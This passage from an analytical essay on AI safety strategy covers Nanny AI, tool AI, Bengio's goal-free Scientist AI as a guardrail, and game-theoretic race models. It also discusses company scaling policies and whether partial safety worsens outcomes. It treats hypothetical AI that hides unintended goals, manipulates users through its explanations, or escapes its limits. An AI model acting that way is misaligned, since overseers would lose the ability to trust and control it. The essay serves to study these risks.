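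The Nanny would be limited by strong inhibitions against altering its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that holds off superintelligence forever.

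These limits still leave a machine in control of the planet. The wiki entry *Nanny AI* records an objection by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. For example, the Nanny would have to predict what most people would think of actions that nobody had yet considered. Goertzel thought the worst problem was keeping a system's goals intact while it radically improved itself, and a Nanny wouldn't radically improve itself. This helps if the danger comes from a billion changes that could each spoil the goals, but not if the makers get the goals wrong at the start.

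In that case the inhibition against changing goals would protect the wrong ones. Goertzel gave the Nanny a duty to listen to people who thought it had misread its instructions, but admitted that it might misread that duty too. When he imagined someone asking what would happen if people found a fatal flaw soon after switching the Nanny on, when they could no longer undo the mistake, his whole answer was "Oops." He defended the Nanny as better than the alternatives, not as safe, and he wanted people to get a feel for it before giving it much power. But its job requires a great deal of power, so at some point they would have to launch it with everything at stake.

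### A tool that only advises

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to avoid launching an untested AGI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he imagined a team with a seemingly airtight argument that its AGI was Friendly, which 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the team launched it, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them.

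Karnofsky's model for a safer system was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. A *tool AI* would use a fixed set of data to work out which action best served a given aim, and show the user that action and its likely effects. An agent would make the same calculation and carry out the action. Karnofsky's limit applies only to this last step, so the tool could be as intelligent as its makers could manage. He hoped people could use it to work out, among other things, how to build a safe agent.

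Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) disputes that the calculation is harmless. Google Maps searches a known network of roads, but a general planner has to invent things. Researchers took about 30 years to produce a program that could solve any Rubik's Cube position within 20 moves, and they had to study the puzzle's structure and design new methods to do it. A planner that could outdo them would have to do original research and write its own code, abilities that are a large part of what makes an AGI dangerous.

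The advice may also be impossible to check. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to tell whether the protein will even fold as predicted. Its makers could program it to prefer plans that users understand, but then it would be choosing explanations based on how they affect users, which is close to manipulation.

That objection is strongest for plans that nobody can test in stages. A biologist who can't follow the reasoning behind a protein design can still make the protein and test it on cells, which provides the feedback Karnofsky wanted. But a government that asked for a plan to stop every rival AGI project could not try the plan on a small scale first.

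Karnofsky argued that if the tool needed more data, it could recommend how to collect it and let people decide. If it helped to improve itself, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. He also thought that tools should be our default picture of AGI, since most software already worked that way. Yudkowsky replied that much software acts without asking because asking is impractical. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* cites the essayist Gwern, who argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would be less intelligent and less efficient than agents. The industry has since moved toward agents, as these critics expected.

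### An AI without goals

By 2025 the leading companies were focusing on agents that could plan and act across almost every kind of work. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a *Scientist AI* instead, which would explain the world without trying to change it. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and *affordances* (the actions open to a system), and they think an AI needs all three to get out of control in the ways they fear. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

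The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues has two parts. One produces theories that explain the data, and the other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, with more weight on the more plausible theories. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, and an action has a 90 percent chance of causing harm under the first and no chance under the second. The system would report a 45 percent chance of harm, whereas an AI that had settled on the second theory would report none. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and to estimate separately whether the sentence is true. It should then learn to explain what people say and do, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, and it keeps no memory from one question to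 the next.

Scientists could use such a system for research, including on how to build a safe superintelligence. It could also act as a guardrail for agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the predictor estimates the likely consequences of a software patch before an agent installs it, and other software blocks the patch if the risk is above a set threshold. *AI Safety* recommends adding other, partly independent checks in case the predictor is wrong.

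A system that only predicts can still affect events. A forecast that a bank will fail may start the panic that ruins it, while a forecast that it will survive may keep its customers calm. In both cases the forecast would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. One remedy in the 2025 proposal is to ask the system what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world.

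A harder problem is that training might produce a system with hidden goals that nobody intended. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that, under their assumptions,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They group all the predictors that training could start from by how large their errors are. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes such predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a thousand. They expect R to be tiny because a predictor could cause a disaster only by consistently underestimating the danger across many questions. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward steering events. This reverses the small-target argument,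 since the dangerous systems are now the rare ones.

How reassuring this is depends on the values of C and R. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but have not measured them. If the best way to predict the world involved something like a planner with its own aims, training might strongly favour dangerous systems and C could be large. They concede that a system might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and their checks could miss those beliefs. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or any agent that people build around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also lack a finished method for labelling the training data as the design requires.

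*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) gives an algorithm for an AGI that does not seek arbitrary power. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and a first AGI has to be safe from the start.

### Who keeps the limits on

Even if a limit works perfectly, someone may remove it. A user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the system to screen the questions and answers, but the system's owners could switch that copy off. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

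The temptation would last as long as the system did. Arbital observes that the makers of a sovereign are tempted mainly while they are building it, whereas the users of a genie have extraordinary power at hand every day. A Nanny's developers might secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel replied that they would have good reason not to, since anyone who suspected it might torture them for the password. He had more faith in an open, international and democratic project.

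People may also remove limits because they are inconvenient. In the comments on Arbital's article, Christiano objected that a genie would need people involved in every medium-term and long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He preferred a system that predicted what people would tell it to do, and thought that waiting for their actual instructions added little safety and had large drawbacks. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a cautious genie would be much easier to build than a sovereign, since it could, for example, make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. Both may be right, in which case competitors will overtake the safer design.

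Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so its builders have to keep up with the best agents. As a short-term measure, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting an existing leading model, but such models learn partly by imitating people, which is one of the sources of hidden goals that the full design tries to avoid. A guardrail also doesn't restrain companies that don't install it. Karnofsky argued that a developer reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would also ignore theories of Friendly AI, so the remedy for such people was security. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will agree on rules more readily if they can get most of the benefits of AI without agents. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability would likewise bind competitors jointly.

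### When the limited system is the better bet

The scores from the earlier example show how much these objections matter. Launching the team's unlimited system was worth 60 points, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. A safer launch after ten years was worth 85, and a careless rival's launch 20. Suppose the team launches a limited system to hold off rivals for the ten years. Let c be the chance that this system itself causes a catastrophe. Let j be the chance that, if it doesn't, it does its job and nobody removes its limits. If it fails at the job, the result is as bad as the rival's launch. The limited system is then worth

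(1 − c) × (85j + 20(1 − j)).

It has to score more than 60 to beat the unlimited one.

| Chance that the limited system causes a catastrophe | Chance of doing the job needed to beat the unlimited system |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 62 percent |
| 10 percent | 72 percent |
| 20 percent | 85 percent |
| 30 percent | Not possible |

Halving the risk from 40 to 20 percent is therefore not enough unless the limited system is also very likely to succeed. A perfectly safe adviser that had no effect on rivals would be worth only 20 points. But if governments were already holding rivals back, the team could wait for the safer launch whether or not the limited system was useful. The limited system would then be a better choice than the unlimited one if its risk of catastrophe were below about 29 percent. Launching nothing in the meantime would be better still, unless the limited system helped with the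 research.

The team can't choose c and j separately, because many of the abilities that help a system do the job would also help it escape control. A Nanny might be very likely to hold off rivals, but a flaw in its goals could be as deadly as one in an unlimited AGI's. A tool or a Scientist AI should be less dangerous, but it can stop a rival only if people act on its advice. The case for a limited system that must do the job itself requires a level of ability high enough to do the job but too low to defeat the limits. The team would need evidence that such a level exists and that its system will stay at that level while people use it.

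## The case that an imperfect attempt beats a careless rival's

A limited system takes time to design and test, and other developers may not wait for it. If one of them launches an AGI with no safety work behind it, the cautious team's better design is no use to anyone. This is the main argument for launching a system that its makers know to be imperfect. They need only believe that it is safer than what a rival would launch instead.

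### Legg's argument

Legg made this case in 2008 in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As he understood it, Yudkowsky planned to work out an extremely robust solution to the problem of Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that researchers without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than the first powerful AGI, so someone else would probably build one first.

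Yudkowsky replied that the two steps were not separate. In his view, building a Friendly AI means ruling out a large share of possible AGI designs as unstable before building one, and nobody can add "do the right thing" as a module afterwards. Legg thought this strengthened his own argument, because Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. If it didn't build AGI first, he thought, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

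Most of the AI researchers Legg talked to thought worrying about AGI safety was nuts, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one "that will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. He advised maximising the safety of the first powerful AGI, since that is probably the one that matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

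Legg's advice leaves open who should build the first AGI. A safety-minded team could try to build it or help whoever was ahead. Nesov liked the second idea if the leaders would stop and let safety researchers work on the design until they understood it, because that would take the leaders out of the race. He saw no point in a month of last-minute tinkering. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic, saying in Open Philanthropy's 2013 transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* that he never had much hope of approaching a project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. Jacob Steinhardt, another AI researcher in the conversation, thought it was more a matter of degree, because the more safety research people have done in advance, the later a developer can add it.

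The argument also requires that launching first stops the rival, or at least makes the rival's system harmless. Suppose a team launches an AGI with a 60 percent chance of being safe to forestall one with a 20 percent chance. If the launch stops the rival, people have a 60 percent chance of surviving instead of 20. But if the rival launches anyway, and either system could destroy the world, people have to survive both. If the risks are independent, their chance is then 12 percent, worse than if the team had done nothing. Legg's argument therefore works best if an intelligence explosion gives the first system a decisive lead. If progress is gradual, the second and third AGIs may matter as much as the first.

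### How long to keep researching

Scott Alexander, a blogger who then wrote as "Yvain", turned Legg's argument into a rule about timing. He granted that the need to beat competitors could be a bad excuse for taking unnecessary risks, but he argued that an AI built with an incomplete theory of safety was more likely to be Friendly than one built by someone who had never considered safety. He concluded that a team should keep researching for as long as it is confident that it could still win, and then proceed as fast as possible.

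Let F be the chance that the team is first, s the chance that its system is safe, and q the chance that the rival's system is safe. If only the first AGI matters, then

chance of a good outcome = F × s + (1 − F) × q = q + F × (s − q).

More research raises s but lowers F. The values of F and s in the example below are invented. The last two columns show the results if the rival's system is 10 or 50 percent likely to be safe.

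| Years of further research | Chance of being first | Chance that the team's system is safe | Good outcome, rival 10 percent safe | Good outcome, rival 50 percent safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 percent | 20 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 1 | 80 percent | 35 percent | 30 percent | 38 percent |
| 2 | 60 percent | 50 percent | 34 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 | 30 percent | 60 percent | 25 percent | 53 percent |
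| 4 | 10 percent | 70 percent | 16 percent | 52 percent |

Against the careless rival, the team should launch after two years. It then has only a 60 percent chance of being first, so a team that insisted on being confident of winning would launch a little too early. Against the better rival, it should wait three years. If it launched within the first year, it would do much worse than if it dropped out and left people with the rival's 50 percent.

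Alexander remarked that Yudkowsky must have a lot of contempt for his competitors, since he had been researching for years and seemed to have no plans to stop. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He said his younger self was about as clever as anyone could be while still trying to charge ahead, though he admitted he was generalising from one example. People that capable, he thought, would soon see the danger and slow down, as he had, and the rest would waste years on vague and frustrating approaches. He said our doom hung on one last thread, the hope that nobody clever enough to succeed could stay reckless for long.

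A commenter objected that clever people can have different values, and that some will risk other people's lives. Oil company executives, for example, are good at getting what they want and seem willing to put third parties at risk. A moral person may also work for an institution that presses them to act on its values. Events have mostly supported Legg and this commenter. The companies now closest to AGI got there by training systems that nobody fully understands, and their leaders are evidently neither stupid nor ignorant of the danger. But these companies also spend money on safety, so they are not quite the rivals Legg had in mind.

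### 10 percent of full safety, or 40 percent of 40

In 2013 Fox and Sotala gave numerical estimates for a similar choice. They thought the Singularity Institute was ahead in safety theory but had no reason to expect a lead in building an AGI, because a team willing to use messy methods that happened to work would beat one that insisted on theory. People at the institute had argued that their design would win anyway, because safety has to be part of an AGI's basic structure and safety research would reveal how to build one. Fox and Sotala replied that turning even a perfect theory into a working system would require many of the same messy compromises.

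They preferred a 40 percent chance of achieving a 40 percent promise of safety to a 10 percent chance of achieving full safety. If "achieving" means being first, the hurried plan has a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) of producing a safe first AGI, and the careful plan has a 10 percent chance.

This comparison treats the world as lost whenever someone else is first. If the rival's system has a chance q of being safe, the careful plan gives a good outcome with probability 0.1 + 0.9q. The hurried plan, with a chance s of being safe, gives 0.4s + 0.6q. The hurried plan is better if

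s > 0.25 + 0.75q.

Suppose the hurried team wins 40 of 100 races. If it had been careful, it would have won ten of those 40 with a fully safe system, and the rival would have won the other 30. For hurrying to improve safety, the hurried system therefore has to be safer than the average of the systems it replaces, a quarter of which are fully safe.

| Chance that the rival's system is safe | Good outcome, careful plan | Good outcome, hurried plan at 40 percent safety | Safety the hurried plan needs |
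|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10 percent | 16 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 22 percent | 32.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 28 percent | 28 percent | 40 percent |
| 30 percent | 37 percent | 34 percent | 47.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 55 percent | 46 percent | 62.5 percent |

Fox and Sotala's hurried plan is the better choice only if the rival's system is more than 80 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, so being safer than the rival isn't enough. They also warned that when people estimate a chance at 99 percent by intuition, the true figure is more like 70. If a careless rival's AGI has a 70 percent chance of ending badly, not 99, then q, the chance it ends well, is 30 percent and their hurried plan is the worse choice.

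The same scepticism applies to the careful plan, because a proof of safety may be wrong. A cryptography researcher in the discussion described a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. If the careful plan had only an 80 percent chance of producing a safe system, the hurried plan would need a chance of 0.2 + 0.75q to match it, which is 35 percent if the rival's chance is 20 percent. Small changes in the guesses can therefore reverse the conclusion.

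Fox and Sotala also wanted the institute to offer its ideas to other AGI developers. Under the formula, if the team follows the careful plan, making the rival's system ten percentage points safer raises the chance of a good outcome by nine points. If the team hurries instead, making its own system ten points safer raises that chance by only four points, because the team wins only 40 percent of the time. A small team that expects to lose the race can therefore do more good by improving the likely winner's system than its own, if the winner will listen.

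### If the 40 percent is really zero

Yudkowsky rejected the numbers. He said he had seen many people propose safety ideas that they thought were 40 percent likely to work but that he knew had no chance. If s is zero, the hurried plan gives a good outcome with probability 0.6q. That is worse than the careful plan, and also worse than not competing with the rival, which gives q.

Yudkowsky also distrusted middling estimates in general. In the 2013 conversation he said that someone who could really guarantee a 90 percent chance of success for a large, complex system could almost certainly push it to 99.99999 percent with slightly more effort. He didn't believe statistical testing could reach even 90 percent. Amodei, who was also there and later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because it contained parts, such as a vision system, whose inner workings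 nobody understood. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about such parts, but not about ones that would let the system change itself, because errors there could compound.

Yudkowsky advised Fox and Sotala to stop imagining complete schemes with a 40 percent chance of working, and instead to pick out one part of the problem, solve it and know that they had solved it. He thought only this kind of work would build the necessary skill, and that anyone who tried it would soon find that making an existing AI safe looked harder than building it.

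That is sensible advice for a team with time, but "no chance at all" is a strong claim to make about other people's ideas. Suppose Yudkowsky is 80 percent likely to be right about a given plan, and the plan is 40 percent likely to work if he is wrong. The plan then has an 8 percent chance of being safe. This is far too low to justify abandoning the careful plan in Fox and Sotala's example, but it might be enough for a team with no other hope.

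Nesov accepted Legg's argument in principle when he said he would launch a design known to have a 1 percent chance of working if doom were otherwise 99.9 percent certain. At those odds, launching makes survival ten times as likely. But he was thinking of a team that had run out of time. If the careful plan still had a 10 percent chance of being first, as in Fox and Sotala's example, switching to a hurried plan with a 1 percent chance of being safe would cut the chance of a good outcome from about 10 percent to less than half a percent.

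The concession didn't extend to changes made without a full understanding of the design. When Legg asked for a concrete case in which he would not want to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI, Nesov answered that such changes wouldn't make it any safer. Legg thought a partly understood system could be partly safe. Their dispute depends more on this disagreement about how safety improves than on anything either of them believed about rivals.

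### An argument that every rival can use

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, considered this argument in the same discussion of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He imagined someone who takes fewer precautions on the reasoning that a competitor is "even more reckless/evil/confused" and that a better chance of winning outweighs the added danger. Shulman said the problem is biased use of this reasoning, not the reasoning itself.

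Two teams that underestimate the safety of each other's systems can both launch too early. In a simple example, each team has a system that is 30 percent likely to be safe if launched now and 60 percent likely if launched in a year. Both teams care only about whether humanity survives, but each wrongly believes that the other's system has a 5 percent chance of being safe, however long the other waits. If a team waits while the other launches now, it expects a 5 percent chance of survival. If both try to launch now and each is equally likely to be first, it expects the average of 30 and 5, or 17.5 percent. So a team that expects its rival to launch now will try to do the same.

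The real chance of survival is then 30 percent, and it would have been 60 percent if both had waited. Neither team gains anything by hurrying, because their systems are equally safe. The race looks necessary only because they have a low opinion of each other. People who have spent years on a project are likely to think well of their own precautions and badly of everyone else's, so five companies could each believe they are the safest when at most one can be right.

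### How a race uses up safety

Shulman later helped build a mathematical model of the problem in which the teams make no such mistakes. In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

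A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is 2, the most capable possible team is ahead of the least capable by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

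Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The researchers thought this was close to the situation in AI research at the time, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In this case, all n teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning.

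Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of another team is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. The gain is therefore s × e × ε/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and then its AI is now more dangerous for nothing, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

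s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and there is a 60 percent chance of disaster.

If the teams know their own capability but nobody else's, the strong ones can afford to be careful. A team with capability x chooses

s = x / (e × (n − 1) + 1),

again with 1 as the limit. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader with a large lead takes full precautions, but one with a rival just behind takes hardly any. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

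| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every case in the table, and reducing the enmity makes it less likely. Armstrong and colleagues expected both results, but they were surprised that the teams are safest when they know least. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses for the average case, whereas one that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. This complicates Alexander's rule, because a team can follow it only by finding out how close its competitors are.

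However, adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still favour fewer teams in most situations and suggest encouraging groups to merge. They would also steer research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage.

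In the case with five teams and a 60 percent risk, no team is making a mistake, yet all five would be better off if they all took full precautions. Each would still have a one in five chance of winning, and there would be no disaster. But any team that then cut its precautions slightly would gain an advantage over the others, so each team can be right that being more careful on its own would only help its competitors.

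These teams all know how dangerous their systems are, whereas Legg was worried about people who didn't. Suppose that one of two teams takes no precautions, so that its AI is certain to cause a disaster, and that nobody knows which team is more capable. With μ at 2, the other team has a 12.5 percent chance of winning if it keeps full safety. Its best choice is to cut its safety to two thirds, which raises its chance of winning to 22 percent and the chance of a good outcome to about 15 percent. Legg was therefore right that the careful team should compromise, but doing so gains only a couple of percentage points. If the reckless team understood the danger, both would take full precautions and there would be no disaster.

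The model is very simple. It assumes that teams choose once, that every precaution slows a team by the same amount, and that nobody can learn from an accident. An experiment with human players gives some support to one part of it, the idea that a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less likely when they were ahead. These patterns mattered more than a player's general willingness to take risks. However, they come from exploratory analyses, and people may behave differently when lives depend on the result.

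Ignorance causes harms that the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

### The argument in company policy

Eighteen years after Legg's comment, a version of his argument appears in the rules that leading companies have written for themselves. The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, published in September 2023. For more than two years, the company promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 ended that promise.

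Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, says that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates its own plans from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026.

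An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress by automating research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead |
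| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show the risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall level of risk reduction |
| A competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment is close to Alexander's rule, since Anthropic will keep working on safety for as long as it is comfortably ahead. But neither commitment to delay applies in the case that worried Legg, where a careless competitor is close behind. In cases the table doesn't cover, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, a possibility it spelled out in an April 2026 revision. It also admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

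Anthropic's change of policy drew a lot of criticism. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", the news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The research organisation GovAI writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that its initial reaction was "rather negative", but stresses that Anthropic wasn't lowering any existing safeguard and was adding regular reports on the overall risk from its models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

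Anthropic's reasoning follows from the argument about careless rivals. A company that promises to stop whatever happens may let a worse developer win. But the old promise may also have reassured competitors that they could slow down without Anthropic overtaking them. In the racing model, a team takes fewer precautions when it expects the others to take fewer, so withdrawing the promise could make rivals less careful too.

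OpenAI allowed for the same argument in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

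These conditions make more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little danger. But a second AGI that might escape human control is a separate threat, and it is no safer because someone else has already launched one. The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer may not prevent this, because a company can easily be slightly more careful than a reckless rival.

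OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cites preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company was preparing, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing costs. Precautions at that price put a company at a disadvantage in a race, but one with a decent lead can probably afford them.

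Amodei writes that the aim of Anthropic's "Race to the Top" is to prove that a company can behave responsibly and to put pressure on others to do the same, rather than to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. When recruits join Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the formula, he is trying to raise q, the safety of the rivals' systems, as well as s. However, he opposes a halt to development partly because he says authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he hasn't entirely given up the argument about rivals.

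Amodei concedes that this strategy works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, and he considers even its best practices woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. The value of the trade depends on how much safer the other companies become and how much time everyone loses, and neither side has estimated these amounts.

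On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company acted on its own, although its policy didn't promise a pause if competitors carried on, which counts against the claim that competition makes any restraint by a single company impossible. But a developer can stop releasing models while it continues to build them, so Anthropic has not yet had to choose between its precautions and its competitive position.

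## How partial safety could make the outcome worse

In arguing for an imperfect attempt, Legg assumes that partial safety is better than none. That is true in most engineering, but a precaution that only partly works can delay a failure until it does more harm, or keep people alive in conditions worse than death. It can also make people willing to launch a system they would otherwise have considered too risky.

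### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who you are certain will fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first. A fall now would break a few bones, but one from higher up would kill her, so you shouldn't give her the chalk.

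They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

- We are sure that AI will have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we take safety measures than if we don't.
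- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, we shouldn't take the measures. The premises allow for luck, since a falling climber might land on a pillow and a powerful AI might fail harmlessly. The argument also doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous later. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

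An optimist would deny that failure is certain. For that to be right, safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, because making accidents rarer only postpones the next one. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast. Every precaution depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and protecting people takes precision that causing damage doesn't. They compare this to darts, where hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target at all. People could use AI to improve safety, but if it were equally capable of protecting and harming people, harm would sometimes get ahead by chance.

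These are good reasons to think the risk will never reach zero, but they don't make failure certain, because the total risk can stay small if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025) criticises a related paper for not showing that very powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their doubts about alignment, including the claim that AIs will form goals that conflict with ours. But even the climbing paper allows that a superintelligence might ignore us, as we ignore ants.

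Another reply is to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing the failure. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. They doubt that such measures would work against a much more powerful system, since undoing damage is harder than causing it. They also argue that a measure can do harm by making the time of failure less predictable, even if the average time stays the same. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A certain failure in year five would then cause 25 units of damage, while equal chances of failure in year one and year nine would give an average of 41.

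They concede, however, that if the cliff had handles, the climber would be less likely to fall and could grab one if she did. She might climb higher and still be safer. Monitoring could do the same for AI if it both discouraged misbehaviour and let people shut the system down in time.

### What happens after the first fall

The climber's fall ends her climb, but an accident that killed 10,000 people might not end the development of AI. Cappelen and colleagues consider this objection through the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack is on the town and kills more people, but you have still saved 2,000 lives. They agree that you should save the village, but reply that AI may be different because an early disaster could lead people to take precautions that prevent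 a later one. Apparent safety could also attract money and bring the final disaster closer.

So the case against a safety measure depends largely on how people would react to an early accident. Suppose that without the measure there will certainly be an early accident that kills h people. Let L be the chance that it leads people to stop or solve the problem for good. If it doesn't, a later catastrophe kills H people. With the measure, the early accident doesn't happen, but there is a chance f of the later catastrophe. The measure reduces the expected number of deaths if

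f × H < h + (1 − L) × H.

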